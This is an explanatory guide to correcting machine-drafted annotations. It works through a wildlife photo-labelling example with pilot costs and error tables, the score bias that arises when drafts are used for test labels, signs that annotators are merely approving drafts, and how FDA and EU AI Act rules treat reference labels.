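The pilot uses 400 random photographs and the eight-person plan above. In these photographs, the program misses 160 animals, labels 120 with the wrong species and marks 60 rocks or shadows as animals. The team plants 40 more errors of each type, which is enough to estimate each undercorrection rate to within 7 or 8 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if errors cluster.

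The next table applies the formula for remaining errors to each type separately and scales the results up to the whole collection:

| What is in the draft | Number | Share that ends up wrong | Errors in the finished labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing animals | 4,000 | 60% | 2,400 |
| Wrong species | 3,000 | 25% | 750 |
| False marks | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| Right labels | 43,000 | 1% | 430 |

Annotating a photograph takes 3 minutes from scratch and 1.8 minutes with the draft, so the draft would save 200 of 500 hours. The total number of errors would hardly change, at 3,880 with the draft and 3,850 without it. But annotators would miss 2,400 animals instead of 1,600, so the draft fails the test the team set.

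The pilot also shows that woodland photographs, a fifth of the collection, contain 60% of the animals that annotators miss when they use the draft. The team therefore tries a second search of these photographs, by a person who cannot see the existing marks. It takes 1.5 minutes per photograph, or 50 hours for all 2,000, and finds 60% of the 1,440 animals still missing there. If the second person names their species correctly, the three options compare as follows:

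| | From scratch | With the draft | With the draft and a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 500 | 300 | 350 |
| Missed animals | 1,600 | 2,400 | 1,536 |
| Wrong species | 2,000 | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| False marks | 250 | 300 | 300 |
| All errors | 3,850 | 3,880 | 3,016 |

The second search takes about three and a half minutes for each animal it adds. Searching every photograph again would take 250 hours and make the whole job slower than labelling from scratch.

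For training data, the team should adopt the draft with the second search, which saves 30% of the hours and removes more than a fifth of the errors. It also missed slightly fewer animals (1,536 against 1,600), but the difference is too small for this pilot to confirm, so the team should expect to miss about as many as when annotating from scratch. The team should also check which species the remaining 1,180 wrong labels involve. If most of them confuse two kinds of deer, a model trained on the data could learn the same mistake, and the team should add a check for that pair.

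The pilot itself takes 90 hours. Two people need 40 hours to label the 400 photographs for the reference and 10 to settle their differences. The annotators need 32 hours for the comparison, and preparing the planted errors takes 8. This reduces the saving from 150 hours to 60, or about 74 once the team leaves out the 400 photographs that already have finished labels. With 2,000 photographs instead of 10,000, the draft and second search would save only 30 hours, less than a pilot of this size takes, so a small project is usually better off labelling from scratch.

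### If the labels will score models

The decision is different if the labels will be used to measure how well models find animals. The program that supplied the drafts finds 46,000 of the 50,000 animals, or 92%. Measured against the corrected labels, it would appear to find 96.7%, because 2,400 of the animals it missed are also missing from the labels, and the 300 false marks that annotators kept count as correct. The second search reduces this figure only to 94.9%. If a better model found the animals missing from the labels, those detections would be counted as errors.

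The project should therefore label its test photographs from scratch, and it needs far fewer of them. Two people can label 1,000 random photographs separately and settle their differences in 125 hours. If those photographs contain about 5,000 animals, the margin of error for the program's 92% is about 0.8 points, or 1.5 if missed animals cluster heavily in some photographs. Both margins are smaller than the bias of nearly 5 points in the labels corrected from drafts. The 400 reference photographs from the pilot can be part of this test set if nobody uses them to develop the models being tested.

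A project that needs both kinds of data can correct drafts for training and keep the 1,000 test photographs separate.

### Warning signs during production

A pilot lasts a few days, and annotators may check less carefully after months of good drafts. Mikulová and colleagues planned to repeat their experiment halfway through the project for a similar reason, to see whether the way of working still affected quality and speed as it had at the start. Between such tests, ordinary production records can show when something may have changed:

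| Warning sign | Possible problem | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Edits fall although the draft has not improved | Annotators are accepting labels unchecked | The new items are easier, or annotators have stopped making trivial edits |
| Different people's labels are nearly identical | They left the same draft untouched, or copied each other | The items are clear and the guideline is precise |
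| Time per item is too short to read it | Annotators are approving items at a glance | The item was empty, or the timer missed some of the work |
| Annotators add almost no objects | They have stopped searching | The program now misses fewer objects |

The pilot supplies the normal values. In the invented project, annotators add 40% of the 4,000 missing animals, or about 16 in every 100 photographs. An annotator who adds only three in 100 typical photographs is very unlikely to have done so by chance. For boxes and outlines, identical coordinates are particularly strong evidence, because two people who each draw a box by hand almost never place it on exactly the same pixels.

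None of these signs proves that the labels are getting worse. At the radiotherapy hospital that Mason and colleagues studied, for example, staff had skipped some edits on purpose. To check whether they are getting worse, the team can have someone label 100 randomly chosen recent items from scratch and compare the results with both the draft and the corrected labels. This takes five hours in the invented project. If the draft labels still contain as many errors as before and annotators are correcting fewer of them, the team can change the screen, shorten the shifts or send some items to a second person.

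### What to do with planted errors afterwards

At the rates above, annotators would leave 42 of the pilot's 120 planted errors in place, and these would stay in the dataset unless someone removed them. The team should keep a list of every item it altered, with the original label and the planted one.

The safest method is to plant errors only in items that already have independent reference labels, then discard the annotators' versions and publish the reference labels. Any other altered item should go to a new annotator with its original draft label, because the first annotator never saw that label and restoring it would leave it unchecked. Before release, a script can compare the finished dataset with the list of planted errors to confirm that none remain.

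If the team keeps planting a few errors during production, annotators may start to recognise the items that contain them. The FDA raises a related concern about reusing test cases for medical devices. It recommends drawing cases at random from a growing collection and limiting how often each one appears, and both measures would work for planted errors too.

The team should tell annotators that some drafts contain deliberate errors and how it will use the results, but not where the errors are or how many to expect. Marzahl and colleagues kept their test realistic by telling their experts that a computer had generated the drafts. In a long project, annotators who discover such a deception may stop trusting the team. However, a warning may make annotators more careful. If they hear it only in the pilot, the pilot results will probably overstate how many errors they catch later. The team can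 avoid this by giving the same warning in production and continuing to plant errors at a low rate. After the pilot, the team should show annotators the errors they missed, which teaches them where the program tends to fail.

### What regulators say about reference labels

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for makers of medical devices that use AI. It recommends that companies describe how they established their reference labels, how uncertain those labels are, what information the clinicians received, and how much the clinicians varied. It also recommends that each annotator work without knowing the others' decisions. It does not settle how to use pre-computed annotations.

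The passages on reference labels and annotation do not mention machine drafts. Two annotators who separately corrected the same draft would meet the advice that they not know each other's decisions, but their labels would not be independent. A company that used drafts could disclose them when it describes what information the clinicians received, and report its pilot results alongside the usual agreement figures.

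The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess whether people can repay a loan. It lists annotation and labelling among the steps that providers must manage properly, and requires datasets to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". It doesn't prescribe a labelling method, so providers have to show that theirs was good enough. A pilot with reference labels made from scratch would be useful evidence.

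These obligations do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives a starting date of 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.
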